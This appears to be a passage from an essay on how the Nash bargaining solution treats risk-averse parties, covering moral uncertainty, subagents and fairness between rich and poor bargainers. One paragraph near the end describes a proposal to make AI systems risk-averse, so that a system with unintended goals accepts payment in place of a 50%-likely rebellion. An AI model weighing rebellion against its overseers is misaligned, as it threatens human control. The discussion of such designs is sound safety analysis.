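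Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover whatever plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions together, so she should. By the same reasoning, a banker who can settle her whole budget today should do so, and her cautious theory then loses 14 percentage points under the Nash solution if disagreement is worth nothing.

### Giving each theory its own share

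Kaczmarek and colleagues' proposal largely avoids this loss. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory starts out owning a share of the agent's resources proportional to its credence. If the theories don't reach a deal, each spends its own share, and this outcome is the disagreement point. Plant (2022) had already explored this kind of approach in *Wheeling and dealing*.

Suppose a donor is torn between two moral theories, one favoring deworming pills for distant children and the other favoring local soup kitchens. Moving a dollar from one cause to the other makes things worse according to one of the theories, so there is no deal to make, and the donor splits the money by credence. A theory with 60% credence controls 60% of the budget whether its utility function is linear or curved.

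The theories do make deals when both can gain. In another case, a donor's credence is split equally between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Acting separately, the first would fund fertility treatment and the second would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories prefer buying malaria nets to that outcome, so the donor spends everything on nets.

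When there are several possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among them by the Nash solution, this time without credences as exponents. Risk aversion matters again, but less. Suppose a matching scheme adds $20 to a $100 budget if two equally credible theories agree on a joint plan. The risk-neutral theory gets $60.20 and the one with square-root utility gets $59.80. If both theories got nothing without an agreement, the risk-averse theory would get only $40 of the $120.

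Ownership is harder to apply when the options can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest instead giving each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to its credence. In one of their cases, a coin toss between the theories' favourite options is worth 15 to one theory and 7.5 to the other, while a compromise is worth 16 and 8, so the theories agree on the compromise. The fallback is again the random dictator. A more cautious theory would accept a worse compromise to avoid the lottery, so its caution can put it at a disadvantage.

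### When both parts share the outcome

In all these budgets, a dollar for one theory is a dollar less for the other, but many of an agent's choices aren't like this. Suppose a donor has two equally weighted parts that both want to raise as much as possible for the same charity. The donor can give a sure sum or pay for an appeal that is equally likely to raise $100 or nothing. One part is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility. If they disagree, the charity gets nothing.

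The neutral part is indifferent between the appeal and a sure $50, and the cautious part between the appeal and a sure $25. The appeal has an expected utility of 50 for the neutral part and 5 for the cautious one, so the product of their utilities is 250. For a sure sum *s*, the product is *s*√*s*, which equals 250 when *s* is about $39.70. The donor as a whole therefore takes a sure $45, which two neutral parts would have turned down.

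(This leaves out lotteries between the two options. If the donor can also randomise, they do so when the sure sum is between about $38 and $41.)

Here, greater caution moves the decision towards what the cautious part wants. If that part's utility is the fourth root of the money, the donor is indifferent at $33. When the parts divide $100, the same change cuts the cautious part's share from $33 to $20. The classical theorem doesn't apply to the appeal because one possible agreement is risky, and risky agreements can favour the cautious side.

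However, the cautious part can never lower the donor's point of indifference below $25, even if it becomes so cautious that it would take a few cents instead of the appeal.

The disagreement point matters here too. If the donor has only these two options and we use the anti-utopia or random-dictator point, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's result for two options applies. For any sure sum between $25 and $50, the donor then tosses a coin to decide which part chooses, so the cautious part has half the influence however cautious it is.

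A cautious value therefore gets a smaller share when the parts divide time or money, but it can still make the agent more careful about risks that all the parts face together.

### What it means for a theory to be risk-averse

A moral theory with a square-root utility function may be risk-averse. It might count every life equally and still rank saving 25 people for certain as equal to a coin flip that saves either 100 people or nobody.

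A subagent or moral theory may also have a goal that is soon nearly satisfied. If someone wants to stay in touch with old friends, a few hours a month may achieve most of what they want. If a theory's only goal is to record every endangered language, the first part of a budget may achieve most of it. Diminishing returns can also come from the outside world. Under a theory that counts all lives equally, extra money becomes less and less valuable if the cheapest lives to save are saved first.

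Lloyd points out that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function need not measure differences in choiceworthiness, so a concave one may reflect a dislike of gambles rather than a falling moral value of each extra dollar.

We can separate the two with Yaari's dual theory, in which a party's caution comes entirely from how it weights probabilities. The table gives the share that a theory with 60% credence gets when it bargains with a risk-neutral one. The second row uses the weighting function *p*² and multiplies the utilities, as Volij and Winter do.

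| Source of the theory's caution | Disagreement worth nothing | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money is worth less and less | 43% | 50% |
| Dislike of gambles | 60% | 50% |

With the random-dictator disagreement point, risk aversion reduces the theory's share of the money by about 10 percentage points, because that disagreement point is itself a gamble. The modeller introduces this gamble, and the banker never has to take it.

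Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory maximises expected utility, so their model excludes theories like the one in the second row. They call this restriction "a little awkward". Lloyd considers it a serious disadvantage, because people may give some credence to theories that put extra weight on the worst outcomes.

The 60% also depends on how we extend Nash's solution to such theories. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra's breakdown test would give the theory less, but maximizing the Nash product seems more suitable here because moral theories don't hold talks that could break down.

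## Is the smaller share unfair?

An arbitrator who applies the Nash solution to the running example gives the neutral party 67 cents and the cautious party 33. Neither did more to earn the dollar, and both get nothing if they disagree. They differ only in how much they dislike gambles, and the agreement doesn't involve a gamble. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, a critique of how economists teach bargaining theory, attitudes to risk are "certainly not a justification" for the Nash division.

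The charge of unfairness is more serious if a party is cautious because it is poor. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, describes a well-known example in which Rich and Poor can have $1,000 if they agree how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Poor accepts because Poor needs the money and Rich can afford to lose the deal. Luban expects most people to find this outrageous, partly because Rich won by "sheer economic bullying".

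Under Nash's rule, Rich gets an advantage without having to threaten anyone. Suppose Rich and Poor have the same tastes, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their total wealth. Rich has a million dollars and is therefore almost risk-neutral about $1,000. The Nash solution gives Poor these amounts:

| Poor's savings | Poor's share of the $1,000 |
|---|---|
| $10 | $231 |
| $100 | $342 |
| $1,000 | $455 |
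| $10,000 | $494 |
| $1,000,000 | $500 |

The less Poor has, the less the rule gives them. If Poor starts with $10, one more dollar after the division would raise Poor's utility about 4,000 times as much as Rich's. Nash's theory gives no basis for comparing their utilities, but the comparison seems reasonable when two people differ only in wealth.

### Bargaining strength and justice

Amartya Sen made a similar objection in 1970, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking article repeats it. When unemployment is high, workers may accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. The Nash solution measures everyone's gains from the disagreement point, whether or not that point is fair.

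Brian Barry developed the objection in 1989 in *Theories of Justice*, using a dispute between two neighbours. Pelligra retells the story in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*. One neighbour wants silence and the other plays loud music. The noisy one has more time and energy for a fight, so the quiet one eventually gives in. Both are better off than if they fought every day, but Barry denies that this makes the agreement fair, because the agreement depends on unequal power. He thinks just principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone had equal moral standing.

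Barry's objection is about unequal fallbacks, but the parties in the running example have the same fallback. The objection still applies if caution is the same kind of weakness as a poor fallback. The quiet neighbour gives in because a long fight would be worse for them than for the other side, and a cautious negotiator gives in because a breakdown would be worse for them. Both agreements depend on how much each side can endure, which has little to do with what they deserve.

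The philosopher David Gauthier takes the opposite view of bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes his theory, in which moral principles are those that rational people would agree to in an idealised bargain. He wants to explain why people have reason to act morally, and someone who would do better without an agreement has little reason to keep it.

This may justify considering the disagreement point, but it doesn't justify the 67–33 split. An even split also leaves both parties better off than no agreement, so both have a reason to accept it. The encyclopedia makes a related point about two soldiers who must decide how to share the danger of defending a mountain pass. Any arrangement both prefer to disagreement seems rationally acceptable, and rationality alone may not determine which one to choose.

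Gauthier doesn't defend the Nash solution either. In *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), he argues against independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, his own rule is very similar to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. That solution also gives the cautious party less than half.

### Whether a subagent can walk away

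One reply to the charge is that Nash's rule only predicts what negotiators will do. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who thinks people misunderstand Nash's motives when they read his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. If two people are going to haggle anyway, predicting that the cautious one will get 33 cents isn't unfair to that person.

The prediction makes sense only if the parties can refuse a deal. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can cause disagreement. Nash also assumes that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining, so the bold party's advantage comes from its willingness to let the deal fail.

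Some parts of a person have something like the power to refuse. Someone who plans to work every evening without rest may find after a week that they can't concentrate. The plan fails whatever they decided, so it makes sense to treat rest as a party that can refuse. Even then, the Nash solution predicts the outcome well only if the conflict between work and rest resembles bargaining in other ways.

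A moral theory has no bargaining strength, because it can't refuse a deal. A donor who half believes a theory can ignore it and still spend the money. They may feel guilty, and guilt may change what they do, but the strength of their guilt needn't match the theory's utility function. So when the banker in the previous section gives her cautious theory 43% of her budget instead of 60%, she can't justify the smaller share by the theory's bargaining strength. She needs some other reason for choosing the rule that produced it.

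### Wants that are soon satisfied

She might reply that the cautious theory loses little, which is plausible if its goal is cheap to achieve. Rausser and Simon's party with kinked utility gets only one cent of the dollar, but an even split would raise its utility by just half a percent or so. If a theory's only goal is to record endangered languages, it seems fair to give it a small grant and spend most of the budget on something else.

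The loss can be larger. A party with square-root utility gets 18% less utility from 33 cents than from 50. And the reply fails if the utility curve reflects only a dislike of gambles. Yaari's party with *g*(*p*) = *p*² values every cent equally, but it values single-prize gambles the same way the square-root party does. An arbitrator who measures utility with such gambles therefore gives it 33 cents, which is worth a third less to it than an even split.

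The answers may also reflect a lack of alternatives. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) show that people act less risk-averse when they gain an outside option, and that an outside option can explain any observed fall in risk aversion. A person with square-root utility would accept a sure 25 cents in place of a coin flip for the dollar. If they had 25 cents to fall back on after losing the flip, they would want 56 cents. That is more than the flip's average payoff of 50 cents, so they would seem to like risk even though their tastes hadn't changed. An arbitrator who treats such choices as a sign of character may give people less because they have nothing to fall back on.

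We also can't tell from a utility curve alone whether someone needs very little or has almost nothing, because either can make the curve rise steeply and then flatten. If Poor starts with $10, the $231 from the Nash solution provides 69% of the utility that the whole $1,000 would, so Poor may look easily satisfied. But moving to an even split would raise Poor's utility by nearly 2,800 times as much as it would lower Rich's.

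Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes deliberately making AI systems risk-averse by training them to value extra resources less the more they have. A system with goals its developers didn't intend would then prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. In the main example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is enough for it to cooperate, because its utility function rates $394 as 98% as good as unlimited wealth. However, $394 is roughly the least it would accept, so it gains almost nothing from the deal, while the Nash solution would give it more than its minimum. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly because future AI systems may be moral patients, whose interests matter for their own sake.

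### Equal percentage gains

A defender of Nash's rule can also object to judging the split by money, since the rule divides utility and treats the parties alike in utility. At the Nash solution, moving a cent from the neutral party to the cautious one lowers the neutral party's utility gain by 1.5% and raises the cautious party's by 1.5%. At an even split, moving a cent the other way would raise the neutral party's gain by 2% and lower the cautious party's by 1%. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), reports that Horace Brock called the rule egalitarian in 1979 because it equalises these percentage changes.

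Percentages don't depend on the unit of utility, so we can calculate them without comparing people. But we can call the result fair only if we assume that 1% of one party's gain matters as much as 1% of the other's. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article argues that this assumption brings in a comparison between people "through a back door". It also cites Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who warned in 1957 that a theory without such comparisons may be too far from reality in some contexts.

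A result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1969 shows how strong the assumption is. For every bargaining problem, we can rescale the parties' utilities so that the Nash solution gives them equal gains and maximises the sum of those gains. In the running example, we divide the neutral party's utility by 0.67 and the cautious party's by 0.58. Both gains are then 1, and their sum of 2 is the highest possible. An even split gives gains of 0.75 and 1.22, which add up to 1.97.

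This combination is less impressive than it sounds, because we had to know the Nash solution before we could choose the scale. For Rich and Poor, the scale is hard to defend. If Poor starts with $10, we have to count each unit of Rich's utility as more than 4,000 units of Poor's, even though they have the same utility function.

Comparing their utilities directly doesn't settle what is fair, either. Maximizing the total would give Poor the whole $1,000, while equalizing the gains would give Poor about one cent, because a cent does as much for someone with $10 as $1,000 does for a millionaire. Luban mentions equal satisfaction as one possible test of a successful negotiation, but here it is much worse for Poor than the Nash solution. Someone who objects to the $231 because Poor is in greater need wants a rule based on how well off people end up, not only on how much they gain.

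The percentages also don't show what the parties receive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prize is worth a dollar if the first party wins and ten dollars if the second does. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select a fair coin toss, just as they would if the prize were a dollar whoever won. For this reason, the economist John Roemer objects to theories of justice that reduce outcomes to utilities.

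### An arbitrator who doesn't know the scale

Mariotti's defence of the Nash solution seems stronger at first, because he accepts that comparisons between people matter. He assumes that there is a fact about how two people's utilities compare, but that the arbitrator can't discover it. He quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who liken such facts to whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

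The arbitrator wants to avoid at least one kind of injustice, which Mariotti takes from work by Patrick Suppes and Sen. A division is unjust if another available division would give more to whoever comes off worse and more to whoever comes off better, even if the parties trade places. Suppose that, on the true scale, we should multiply the cautious party's utility by 0.9:

| Division | Neutral party's gain | Cautious party's gain |
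|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Nash solution | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The worse-off party gets 0.52 under the Nash solution, compared with 0.50 under the even split, and the better-off party gets 0.67, compared with 0.64. The even split is therefore unjust by this test. If we compare it with every available division, not only the Nash solution, it fails for any multiplier between about 0.71 and 1.14. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails for any multiplier between 1 and about 1.15.

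Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always picks a division no other available division can beat on any scale, even if the bargainers trade places. Trading places doesn't change the product of the two gains, so no available division can beat the one with the largest product. Any other division has a smaller product, so the Nash solution beats it on some scale. The proof doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives.

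This is a good reason to use the Nash solution if we know nothing about how the utilities compare, but we often know something. An arbitrator who sees that one person has $10 and the other has $1 million has some idea who needs the money more. The test is also very weak, because on the scale that Rich and Poor share, it allows the arbitrator to give Poor one cent, $231 or the whole $1,000.

The defence is harder to apply to moral theories. If their scores have no common unit, there is no true scale on which the agent could turn out to have been unjust, so the agent has no reason to guard against this injustice.

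### Dividing the goods equally

The simplest remedy is to divide the dollar in half, so that neither party prefers the other's share. Economists call such a division envy-free. Risk aversion doesn't affect whether a division is envy-free, because that depends only on how each party ranks the shares.

If there are several goods, giving everyone the same bundle wastes gains, because people want different things. They can instead start with equal shares and trade at market prices, as in the earlier example with wine and oil, where Ann's caution made no difference. Nobody envies anyone else afterwards, since everyone could have bought what anyone else did.

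Trading also helps when the total is uncertain. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 50 cents or $1.50, and each party owns half. The cautious party's half is worth as much to it as a sure 46.7 cents, while the neutral party's half is worth 50 cents. The neutral party can take over the risk and pay the cautious one a fixed sum between those amounts. The parties still have to bargain over this sum, but the cautious party can't end up with less than 46.7 cents.

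An equal division ignores everything else that might matter. Luban notes that if we want to distribute money according to need, Poor should perhaps get $950. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking article, one of two people on holiday in Greece finds $100 on the ground, but only the other is carrying a passport, which they need to exchange the money. Both may agree that the finder deserves more than half.

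According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can also be impossible to avoid both envy and waste when people have unequal skills and produce the goods themselves. An equal division between moral theories would ignore how likely each one is to be true. The natural substitute is to give each theory a share proportional to the agent's credence in it, as Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, but an agent can't always divide a choice between theories.

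### Measuring value without gambles

Another remedy keeps the Nash solution but measures utility without asking about lotteries. The arbitrator could ask the parties to compare improvements directly, as in Peters's 1992 criterion. A party that values every cent equally but dislikes gambles would say that the second 50 cents is worth as much as the first. The arbitrator would then treat that party's utility as linear, and the party would get 50 cents against a risk-neutral opponent.

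This answers the complaint that the rule penalises a dislike of gambling. It doesn't help Poor, whose first dollars really do matter more than later ones. Measuring that difference better only makes us more confident that the Nash solution gives Poor less than half.

The arbitrator also has to rely on what people report about their feelings, because their choices among sure amounts show only that they prefer more money to less. A party that values each extra cent less than the last could claim to value every cent equally and get a larger share, just as a cautious party can gain by hiding its caution. With moral theories, the arbitrator would need to know how much better one outcome is than another according to each theory. Some theories may specify this, but others may only rank outcomes.

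### Giving the cautious party more weight

We can also compensate the cautious party directly by giving its utility a larger exponent in the Nash product. At an even split in the running example, a 1% larger share raises the neutral party's utility by 1% and the cautious party's by only 0.5%. The cautious party therefore needs twice the neutral party's exponent to get 50 cents.

To choose these weights, we have to know what goods the parties are dividing. The two risk-neutral business partners in the first section, whose payments don't have to add up to a dollar, have the same utility set as the parties in the running example. With equal weights, the Nash solution pays them 67 cents and 58 cents. Giving the second party twice the weight makes the shares equal in the running example, but it pays the partners 50 cents and 71 cents, which is less equal than before.

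The weights needed for an even split can change with the stakes, so we can't always set them once and apply them to many decisions. If Poor has $10 and is dividing $1,000 with Rich, an even split requires weights of about 4 to 1 in Poor's favor. If they are dividing $100, it requires only about 2 to 1. And if we already know the goods and want an even split, we could divide them evenly without using weights.

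Extra weight causes another problem inside a single agent, where weights often stand for credence. A person who thinks two theories are equally likely would have to treat the cautious one as if it had a two-thirds chance of being true. This would also affect decisions in which its caution isn't a disadvantage. In the earlier charity example, a donor with two equally weighted parts is indifferent between a risky appeal and a sure $39.70. If the cautious part has twice the weight, the sure amount falls to about $35.40. The donor would then accept a sure $37 that they would otherwise have turned down, even though the extra weight was meant only to make the division of money fairer.
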